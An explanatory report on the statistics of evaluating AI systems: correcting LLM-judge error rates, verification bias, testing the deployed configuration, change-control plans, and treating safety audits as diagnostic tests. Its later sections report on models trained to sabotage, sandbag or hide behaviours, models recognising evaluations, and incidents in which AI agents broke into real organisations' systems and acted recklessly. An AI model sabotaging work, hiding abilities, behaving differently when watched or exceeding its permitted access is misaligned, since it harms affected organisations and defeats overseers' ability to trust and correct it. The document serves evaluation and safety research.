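When p is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is Sp − 1, which is at most zero, so the corrected defect rate is zero or negative whatever the reviewers found. If the gate were known to catch 80% of defective conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would still suggest that fewer than about 4% were defective. But this gate had missed all 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, and a gate that never flags anything gives the same result whether the agent is good or bad.

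The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The gate did not use these notes or the judge's scores, and was triggered only when the agent failed to respond or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest connecting the gate to the judge's findings and giving the judge categories for problems such as mishandled order confirmations, which it had been recording under "brand voice". The resulting flags would contain at least some information to correct, but someone would have to measure their accuracy first.

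Human labels aren't perfect either. When two people independently read 80 of the agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. A correction based on either person's labels would not account for the defects that person missed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method, corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. People label a random sample of the answers under evaluation, and the developer measures how far the judge's rate on that sample is from theirs. Suppose the judge flags 65 of 1,000 sampled answers as hallucinations and people find 20. The judge's rate is 4.5 percentage points too high, so the developer subtracts 4.5 points from the judge's rate on all the other answers. If the judge also flags 6.5% of those, the estimate is 2%.

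A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

The developer chooses the weight λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a poor judge makes the estimate very unstable.

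Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided the labelled answers are a random sample. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, given 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers.

| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 2% (points) | At a true rate of 30% |
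|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| PPI | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| PPI++ | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The judge helps with every method when hallucinations are common. When they are rare, its false alarms add so much noise that Rogan–Gladen and plain PPI are less precise than the human labels alone, while PPI++ is slightly more precise. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes such gains as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. The effective sample size for PPI++ is about 1,200 when the true hallucination rate is 2% and nearly 2,200 when it is 30%.

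Tests of real judges are also discouraging. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction than with direct checking of a random sample of answers. On a benchmark with images, no pairing would have. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right so often that a judge could score well by accepting nearly every answer.

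Even these results favor the judges, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers for calibration. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of seven judges beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, though one did on an easier benchmark. Neither group's comparison includes PPI++, which can do better.

PPI's main weakness is that it needs a random sample of the answers being evaluated. Suppose a developer instead uses a ready-made calibration set in which half the answers are hallucinations. The judge flags 42.5% of that set, so it appears to undercount hallucinations by 7.5 points. Adding 7.5 points to the judge's 6.5% gives 14%, when the true rate is 2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct rate here, as long as the judge's error rates were the same on both sets. A developer that can draw a fresh random sample should usually prefer PPI++.

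### Checking only the flagged answers

The judge may be more useful for deciding which answers people should read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with this use and adding a statistical correction only if it improves the result enough to be worthwhile. But people who read only what the judge flags, as the physicians at Pieces Technologies did, can't count what it missed.

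Medical researchers call the resulting error "verification bias". *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) explains that doctors normally refer patients for a reference test because earlier results were worrying. That is good care, but it means researchers who rely on hospital records know little about patients with reassuring results.

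In the example of 10,000 answers, people who checked all 650 flags would confirm 160 hallucinations. The developer might then report a rate of 1.6%, leaving out the 40 that the judge missed. The developer might also say that the judge caught every known hallucination, which would be true because nobody had looked for others. Based on these checks alone, the true rate could be anywhere between 1.6% and 95.1%, depending on how many of the 9,350 unflagged answers contained hallucinations.

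The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged answers too. If people read one in ten of these, they would expect to find four hallucinations, each representing about ten among all the unflagged answers.

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Checked by people | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 650 | 160 | 160 |
| Cleared | 9,350 | 935 | 4 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,585 | 164 | 200 |

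The estimated rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described the corresponding correction for medical tests in 1983. It estimates sensitivity as

Se = (F × a) / (F × a + C × b)

where F and C are the shares of answers that the judge flags and clears, and a and b are the shares of hallucinations found among the checked answers in each group. Here the result is 80%. Someone who used only the checked answers, without scaling up, would calculate a sensitivity of 160 out of 164, or 98%. They would also put the specificity at 66% instead of 95%, because the checks include every false alarm but only a tenth of the sound answers that the judge cleared.

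*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how this could mislead a doctor. In its hypothetical cancer screening programme, 100 of 500 patients have abnormal scans. Of these, 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The corrected figures are 57% and 91%, so a scan that seemed good at detecting cancer is actually better at identifying patients who don't have it.

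The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few cases. It would have been 77% if the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. One false negative would have reduced the figure to 70%.

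The interval for 4 out of 935 implies between 16 and 102 missed hallucinations among the cleared answers. The judge's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 91%, but the overall hallucination rate varies less, from about 1.8% to 2.6%. Without the judge, people would have to read about 3,500 random answers instead of 1,585 to estimate the rate this precisely. Using the judge therefore saves a lot of reading for a developer that wants only the rate, but a developer that wants to advertise the judge's sensitivity needs to check many more of the cleared answers.

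Only 160 of the 650 flagged answers (25%) are hallucinations, so people still spend most of their reading on false alarms. Real tools can do worse. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that detect fabricated citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were fake, only about 16% of flags would be correct even for the best tools. It considers a tool with many false alarms worthwhile if people can filter them out and a missed fabrication would be serious.

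Developers without a judge can group answers in other ways. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the confidence it reported. These confidence ratings were often inaccurate, but labeling a random sample from each group still gave an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received more labels and 4.6 points when every group received the same number, because many of the labels then went to very small groups.

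Begg and Greenes' correction assumes that, among answers given the same verdict by the judge, those that people check are as likely to be wrong as those they don't. If people check cleared answers only after a user complains, they will probably find far more hallucinations than in a random sample, and scaling up will exaggerate the total. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a prostate cancer study where almost no negative results were checked. Of 221 men with negative results on all three screening tests, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a suspicious area. Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference test to a random sample of people with negative results.

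The same bias can enter when software chooses the evidence that reviewers see. In an early round of Ravikumar's study, the matching rule under test also selected the catalogue entries that the human could compare with each title. If the rule had missed the right entry, the human never saw it and couldn't record the mistake. The rule appeared to recognise 100% of genuine titles in the catalogue where it made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and repeated the work with a separate search tool.

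## Which version and set-up is tested

A study can use representative cases and correct answers and still mislead customers if the developer tested something other than what it sells. FDA warns that choosing the right patients isn't enough to make a study's results reflect real-world performance, a property called external validity. It recommends testing the final version of a device according to its final instructions for use, with several copies of the device, users with a range of expertise, and a range of operating conditions.

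The final version of an AI product is the whole configuration, including the system instructions (standing text the model receives before the user's request) and settings such as how long the model may reason.

| FDA's recommendation | Equivalent for an AI product |
|---|---|
| Final version of the device | The exact model version, with the tools, settings and safeguards that customers will get |
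| Final instructions for use | The system instructions, and any guidance the developer gives users |
| Several devices | Repeated runs, and each cloud service that supplies the model |
| Users with a range of expertise | New and experienced users who write their own requests |
| A range of conditions | Each interface, and both short and long conversations |

### The software around the model

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much some of these choices matter. Gringras put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds (software that organises a model's work, for example by dividing a task into steps). With ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. With the second scaffold, a copy of the model criticised the model's answer, which the model could then revise. With map-reduce, the model split the question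 into parts, answered each separately and combined the results.

The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

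Gringras pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and published a list of departures from the plan. Gringras added the sycophancy questions later because the original ones turned out to test factual knowledge.

When the models received the questions directly, 75.9% of their answers were safe, though "safe" means something different on each benchmark. Map-reduce lowered this to 68.6%, a fall of 7.3 percentage points (interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds each lowered it by only 0.8 points. Gringras tested whether changes this small were practically equivalent to no change, which requires more than failing to find a difference. The whole 90% interval had to lie within 2 points of zero, a margin set in advance. ReAct met this criterion, with an interval from −1.2 to −0.3.

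Map-reduce did worse partly because the models usually left out the answer options when they split up a multiple-choice question, so they worked on the parts without seeing them. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. So the lower scores aren't evidence that the models had become less careful, although anyone using this software would still have received the worse answers.

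The average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score of five models by only 0.4 points, but the scores of two of them changed greatly in opposite directions.

| Share of answers that were not sycophantic | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |

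Opus's lead fell from 38 points when the models were questioned directly to about 2 with map-reduce, a drop of 35.6 points. A company choosing between these models for a map-reduce product would have learned very little from the direct test.

The wording of a scaffold's internal instructions can matter as much as its structure. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and varied only how forcefully the model was told to look for problems. The most forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by between 2 and 22 points. Models more often answered that the question couldn't be settled, even when the passage contained the answer. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 19 points. A developer that rewrites its system instructions after testing may therefore need to test again.

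Even the choice of cloud service can affect a result. Gringras tested Gemini 3 Pro through three services. On multiple-choice questions, 3.0% of the model's responses through one service had no readable answer, compared with 0.6% through the other two. The service with the higher rate had limited response length, which may have cut some answers off. Gringras also discarded 2,000 results because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered instead.

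### The form of the question

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in two forms, multiple-choice and open-ended.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

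On the three safety benchmarks, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed the score by about 5 to 20 points and also changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions, and Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open-ended ones. Most people type questions into a chatbot without answer options, so the open-ended version is closer to ordinary use. But an LLM judge graded the open-ended answers, while a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

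The grader is also part of the test's set-up. An earlier version of the study used a list of rules, instead of an LLM judge, to detect refusals. Gringras later found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score that combined all four benchmarks. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 would mean that differences in the score mostly reflect stable differences between models. The estimate was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That interval is too wide to show whether a combined score is worthless or quite good, which is reason enough not to base a deployment decision on it.

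The scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds may still matter for a developer's own model, because opposite changes in different models cancel out in such an average.

The 7.3-point fall is unlikely to apply to every product that uses map-reduce. Gringras built simple scaffolds for the experiment, and map-reduce software is meant for dividing up large tasks, not for answering short multiple-choice questions. Gringras also used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to build much of the experiment's software. Without Opus's results, the fall was 5.6 points. The benchmarks cover fairly mild problems, and it is unknown whether tests for dangerous capabilities are equally sensitive to the set-up.

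### Tests of chatbots on voting questions

People can agree on a test's results and still disagree about whether it used the right configuration. Suppose a nonprofit asks a chatbot voting questions through the chatbot's developer interface, which lets other software send requests to the model, and finds that a third of the answers are wrong.

The chatbot's developer might object that this interface lacks some of the safeguards on its website. The nonprofit might reply that it got comparable results on the website.

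Both interfaces are worth testing, but the results support different claims. Voters who use the website need to know how the chatbot performs there. A company building a voting guide on the developer interface needs the results from that interface, and should know whether it has to add its own safeguards.

The nonprofit can show that the two sets of results are comparable only if it asks enough questions. If it asked 100 questions through each interface and received 33 wrong answers both times, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from −13 to +13 percentage points. It would need about 480 questions per interface to fit a 90% interval within 5 points of zero, as in Gringras's equivalence test.

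Testers can avoid much of this argument by including several set-ups from the start. In early 2026 States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT through a free subscription. It tested Google's AI in a private browsing session and also through an account with a history of visiting election-sceptic pages. Under all three conditions, the platforms were inconsistent about where they directed voters.

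The date of a test matters too. OpenAI announced in a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included information from Democracy Works on registration, deadlines and voting locations. A test completed before that information was added wouldn't describe the ChatGPT that voters used on election day.

The correct answers can change as well. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) also tested models on election questions. Its publisher, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chose ten states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. An unchanged chatbot that gave the correct registration deadline in August could therefore be wrong by October.

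### Repeated answers to the same question

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model's score may vary between runs of the same test. Gringras set this randomness to zero for every model that allowed it. That makes set-ups easier to compare, but a developer whose customers will use a different setting should test with that setting.

Another option is to ask each question several times, but the repeated answers aren't independent cases, just as sentences from the same clinical note aren't. If a model gets a question wrong because it lacks a fact, it will probably get it wrong again. FDA advises companies with several samples per patient to consult the agency's statisticians.

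The usual correction is to calculate an effective sample size. With n questions, each asked k times, it is

effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. It is 1 if the model always gets the same result on a given question, and 0 if repeated answers are no more alike than answers to different questions. For a model with an error rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.7, the figures are:

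| Test | Answers | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 100 questions, ten times each | 1,000 | 137 | ±6.7 points |
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

A developer that treated the ten repetitions as 1,000 separate cases would report an interval of ±2.5 points, when the correct interval is more than twice as wide. Gringras had a similar problem, because each of the 2,617 questions could appear up to 24 times, once for every combination of model and set-up. Gringras therefore calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers.

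Repeating questions still helps measure consistency. Suppose two models each have a 20% error rate, but one always fails the same fifth of the questions, while the other has a 20% chance of failing any question on each attempt. Over five attempts, the first model fails at least once on 20% of the questions and the second on 67%. Asking again would often expose the second model's mistakes but never the first's.

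Repeated runs also give a baseline for judging changes. On Gringras's control set of factual questions, map-reduce changed the result on 30.9% of items but moved the average score by only 0.8 points. Repeating the direct test would show how many of these changes came from ordinary variation between runs.

### Studies of outdated models

Many published studies test models that are well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of them, they compared the tested model with the best one publicly available at the time. They measured the models with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

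The median gap was 10.45 points and growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Some of the gap came from researchers choosing a smaller model, such as GPT-4o-mini, when a more capable one from the same family was already available.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may also be more careful about which model they test, so this figure could understate the gap in the literature as a whole.

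The papers often left out other configuration details. Some models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full papers about such models reported which setting the researchers used. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the study tested a small, older model without web search.

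Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. An old result can also still be useful. A clinic that uses an older model because it is cheaper needs a study of that model.

### Approving changes in advance

A developer could object that its products change faster than anyone can study them. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the leading companies release new models every few weeks or months, while academic papers take much longer. If every update required a new study, users might have to wait for improvements, including fixes for known errors.

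Makers of medical AI have the same problem, because they generally need to submit to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can get some changes approved in advance. The company submits a plan that describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another submission.

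FDA gives several hypothetical examples in the 2024 edition of the guidance.

| Device and planned change | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor: fewer false alarms | Retraining on more data, if false alarms fall and sensitivity stays within a set margin | A new claim to predict that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin-lesion software: more cameras | Two smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
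| Ventilator software: better settings for one group of patients | Retraining, then testing as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator example shows that a company that plans a change must also test it as planned. Departing from the planned test can have legal consequences, including seizure of the product.

In the patient-monitor example, the company compares each new version's sensitivity with the original device's, not the previous version's. This prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were allowed to add half a percentage point to the previous version's error rate, ten updates could raise it from 2% to 7%.

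### A change plan for an AI product

An AI developer could publish a similar plan with its accuracy claim, even where no regulator requires one. For software that summarises hospital records for doctors, the plan might divide changes into three groups.

| Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|
| No new study | A new billing page; more servers running the same model with the same settings, after a brief check that the outputs match |
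| Retest before release | A new model version; rewritten system instructions; a new search tool; a different limit on response length; a changed safeguard |
| The claim no longer applies | Summaries written for patients instead of doctors; a new language; advice on treatment; no doctor checking the summaries, if the claim assumed one; a failed retest |

For the third group, the developer needs a new study before making an accuracy claim about the new product, though the product itself isn't prohibited. A new model may also gain an ability that nobody planned for, as in FDA's patient-monitor example. The old claim can stand if the model passes the retest, but any claim about the new ability needs separate evidence.

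If the developer replaces the LLM judge that grades the product's summaries, the old and new error rates are no longer comparable, even though the product hasn't changed. Before using the new judge in a retest, the developer should measure its errors and have it regrade some of the old summaries.

A retest can be much quicker than the original study. Suppose the software makes errors in 2% of summaries, and the plan allows this to rise by less than one percentage point. The developer runs the new version on records for which doctors have already checked the old version's summaries. If the new version is just as accurate and half of its errors are on the same records as the old one's, the number of records it needs is about

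n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / m²

Here d is the share of records on which only one of the two versions makes an error (2%), and m is the permitted increase (1%). The constants give a 95% one-sided confidence level and an 80% chance that an equally good version passes. The result is about 1,240 records. At five minutes each, a small team of doctors could check the new summaries in a week, spending just over 100 hours in total.

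Repeatedly using the same records makes the test less trustworthy, because the people who build the product may start to adjust it to those records. The developer could keep the records away from these people and replace some with recent cases for each retest. New cases would also help catch kinds of error that the old version never made.

A developer could also get a worse version approved by trying repeatedly. A version whose true error rate has risen by the full percentage point still has about a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tried 20 such versions, each on fresh records, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The plan should therefore require the developer to publish the number of failed attempts alongside the successful attempt.

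FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes. A plan to adopt whatever model another company releases next year is much less specific than any of FDA's examples. The developer can specify the test in advance, but it can't assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. It would be safer to limit the plan to minor updates and carry out a broader study when the underlying model is replaced.

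None of this works if the developer doesn't know a change has happened. Gringras found out only afterwards that the wrong Gemini model had answered some of the questions, and a hospital's software could switch models in the same way. The developer should record which model version produced each summary, and get its supplier to keep that version available until the retest is finished. FDA also recommends telling users what has changed and how the current version performs. For an AI product, that could be a public version history listing each configuration, its test date and its error rate.

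## Safety evaluations as tests for dangerous behaviour

A change plan keeps an error rate up to date, but a developer must also answer questions about a new model that no error rate covers, such as whether it would sabotage its users' work or is hiding a dangerous ability. For these questions, the evaluation corresponds to the index test and the model to the patient.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 5% chance of having some dangerous trait (the prior probability). The developer runs an evaluation that 90% of harmless models would pass, so its specificity is 90%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, 50 of them dangerous.

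| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that fail | 40 | 15 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 35 |
| Harmless models that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Chance that a model that failed is dangerous | 30% | 14% |

The last two rows are posterior probabilities, meaning the developer's estimates after seeing the result. A pass is reassuring if the sensitivity is 80%, but the developer learns little from it if the sensitivity is 30%. At 10%, dangerous models would pass as often as harmless ones, and the probability that the model is dangerous would stay at 5%. A developer that has never measured the sensitivity can't tell which of these cases applies.

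The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − Se) / Sp

The multiplier is 0.22 for the better evaluation and 0.78 for the worse one. Specificity has little effect on how to interpret a pass. Raising it from 90% to 100% would only lower the better evaluation's figure from 1.2% to 1.0%.

Passing several weak evaluations isn't necessarily better evidence of safety than passing one. If a model passes three evaluations that each have a sensitivity of 30%, and their errors are independent, the probability of dangerous behaviour falls to 2.4%. But if all three miss the same models, it falls no further than it would after one pass.

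The prior matters as much as the test, and it also needs evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the new ones, and then that its alignment assessment supports the same conclusion. The argument from experience is partly circular, because earlier models also had to pass audits of uncertain sensitivity. Months of real use do add independent evidence. But the report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make older models a poor guide.

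### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

Researchers have few naturally flawed models on which to measure sensitivity, so they make their own. They train a flaw into a model and ask auditors to look for it without telling them what it is.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

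The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these went unnoticed among thousands of conversations with milder problems. The human found these examples by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditors had much more trouble. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide their real ability during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours, flagged all three harmless models, and judged only Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, fit for release. In the second phase, when they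 could also train the models, they identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other sandbagger.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger collection of 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the models were trained not to confess to them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

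| Audit | Flawed models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | None included |

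The first three rows contain too few models to give useful rates. Detecting three out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity of 44%, and at that sensitivity a model that passed in the earlier example would have a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from their ten models, five of which came from a trial game.

*AuditBench* has enough models but no harmless ones, so it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate. The agent has to make ten guesses about every model, so it would produce ten suspicions about a harmless one too. The average also combines behaviours with very different detection rates. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but undue deference to users in only 17 of 64. Repeating the audit would therefore help less than the average suggests.

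Researchers can also vary how strong the planted flaw is. *CleanScore* (2026) does this in simulations of a different kind of audit, which checks whether a model does suspiciously well on the public version of a benchmark. The simulations add an advantage of known size to real results. With 200 original questions, the audit detected a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time, but on a set of school mathematics problems it detected a five-point advantage only about half the time. An audit for sabotage could similarly include models that sabotage one task in five, one in fifty and one in a thousand. Its developer could then report how often a model must sabotage tasks before the audit is likely to detect it.

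### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Medical studies overestimate accuracy when they recruit only severe cases, and testing on planted flaws could have the same effect. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal representations. Behaviour that emerges more diffusely in ordinary training may be harder to find. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test were also an easy case because nobody had trained them to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage the company.

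On the other hand, planted flaws can be unusually difficult to find. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models learned to imitate a weaker model, as a malicious developer might arrange to fool an evaluator. A model that came to underperform by accident would lack this training and might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to expose it. Taylor and colleagues therefore think real sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect than the planted kind.

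How researchers make a flawed model greatly affects audit results. Averaged across tools, the agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audited models with planted biases in clinical decisions, found that audits without access to a model's internals did better when the bias appeared more often in the model's reasoning (correlation 0.79).

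The type of flaw matters even more in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which tested a statistical check for sandbagging. With the false alarm rate fixed at 10%, the check flagged 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging. If each kind had a 5% prior probability, a pass would reduce the probability of targeted sandbagging to about 0.5%, but that of uniform sandbagging to only about 4.6%.

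So a single sensitivity for "hidden flaws" would be misleading. A developer could report the sensitivity for each kind of flaw and base its decision on the lowest relevant one. Even this might be too optimistic, since a real flaw could be harder to find than any planted one. Poor results are easier to interpret, because auditors who can't find a crude, unconcealed flaw are unlikely to find a subtle version.

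### Why evaluations miss real problems

By 2026 there were also some natural cases. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after an evaluation partner mistakenly left an internet connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both problems before release, but its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

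One reason was that the test scenarios were too narrow. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) examines another case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It traces the break-in to four kinds of behaviour and argues that standard tests don't measure most of them. Such tests usually look for one behaviour in one run, whereas the incident combined several behaviours over thousands of runs. Some of the steps weren't especially alarming on their own.

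Evaluators may also put in too little effort. Slocum and colleagues gave an automated auditor only a general description of each of four behaviours, and it produced all four in other models. But one behaviour appeared so rarely that it accounted for most of the computation.

A rare behaviour is as easy to miss in a few attempts as a rare error is in a small sample of summaries. The table assumes that attempts are independent.

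| Chance per attempt | Detected in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | About 160 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 1,600 |

An evaluation's sensitivity therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluators make. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts would usually pass a 100-attempt evaluation, though with millions of users it could misbehave many times a day. Better searching can reduce the computing needed. Slocum and colleagues needed 2.2 times less to have an 80% chance of producing the rarest behaviour when the automated auditor could learn from earlier rounds. But they knew which behaviours to look for, and an evaluator working before the incident wouldn't have.

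Scores on tests for dangerous abilities also depend on how hard testers try to bring those abilities out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, warns that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a weak attempt by the testers.

Finally, the model may recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

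This measures ability, and models that can recognise a test when asked don't necessarily think about it unprompted or behave differently because of it. The real conversations also came from public sources, so they may not be typical of those that any one company's models have.

Sensitivity could fall a lot if dangerous models recognise an evaluation. Suppose the evaluation would catch 80% of them if none recognised it, but half do and behave well. Its sensitivity falls to 40%, and the probability that a model that passes is dangerous is 3.4% instead of 1.2%. Planted flaws would reveal this only if some of the flawed models also behaved well whenever they recognised a test, which Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to do.

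### Bad behaviour in a simulation

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions will have no real consequences. Anthropic built a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercises and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all the harmful runs, the models' reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

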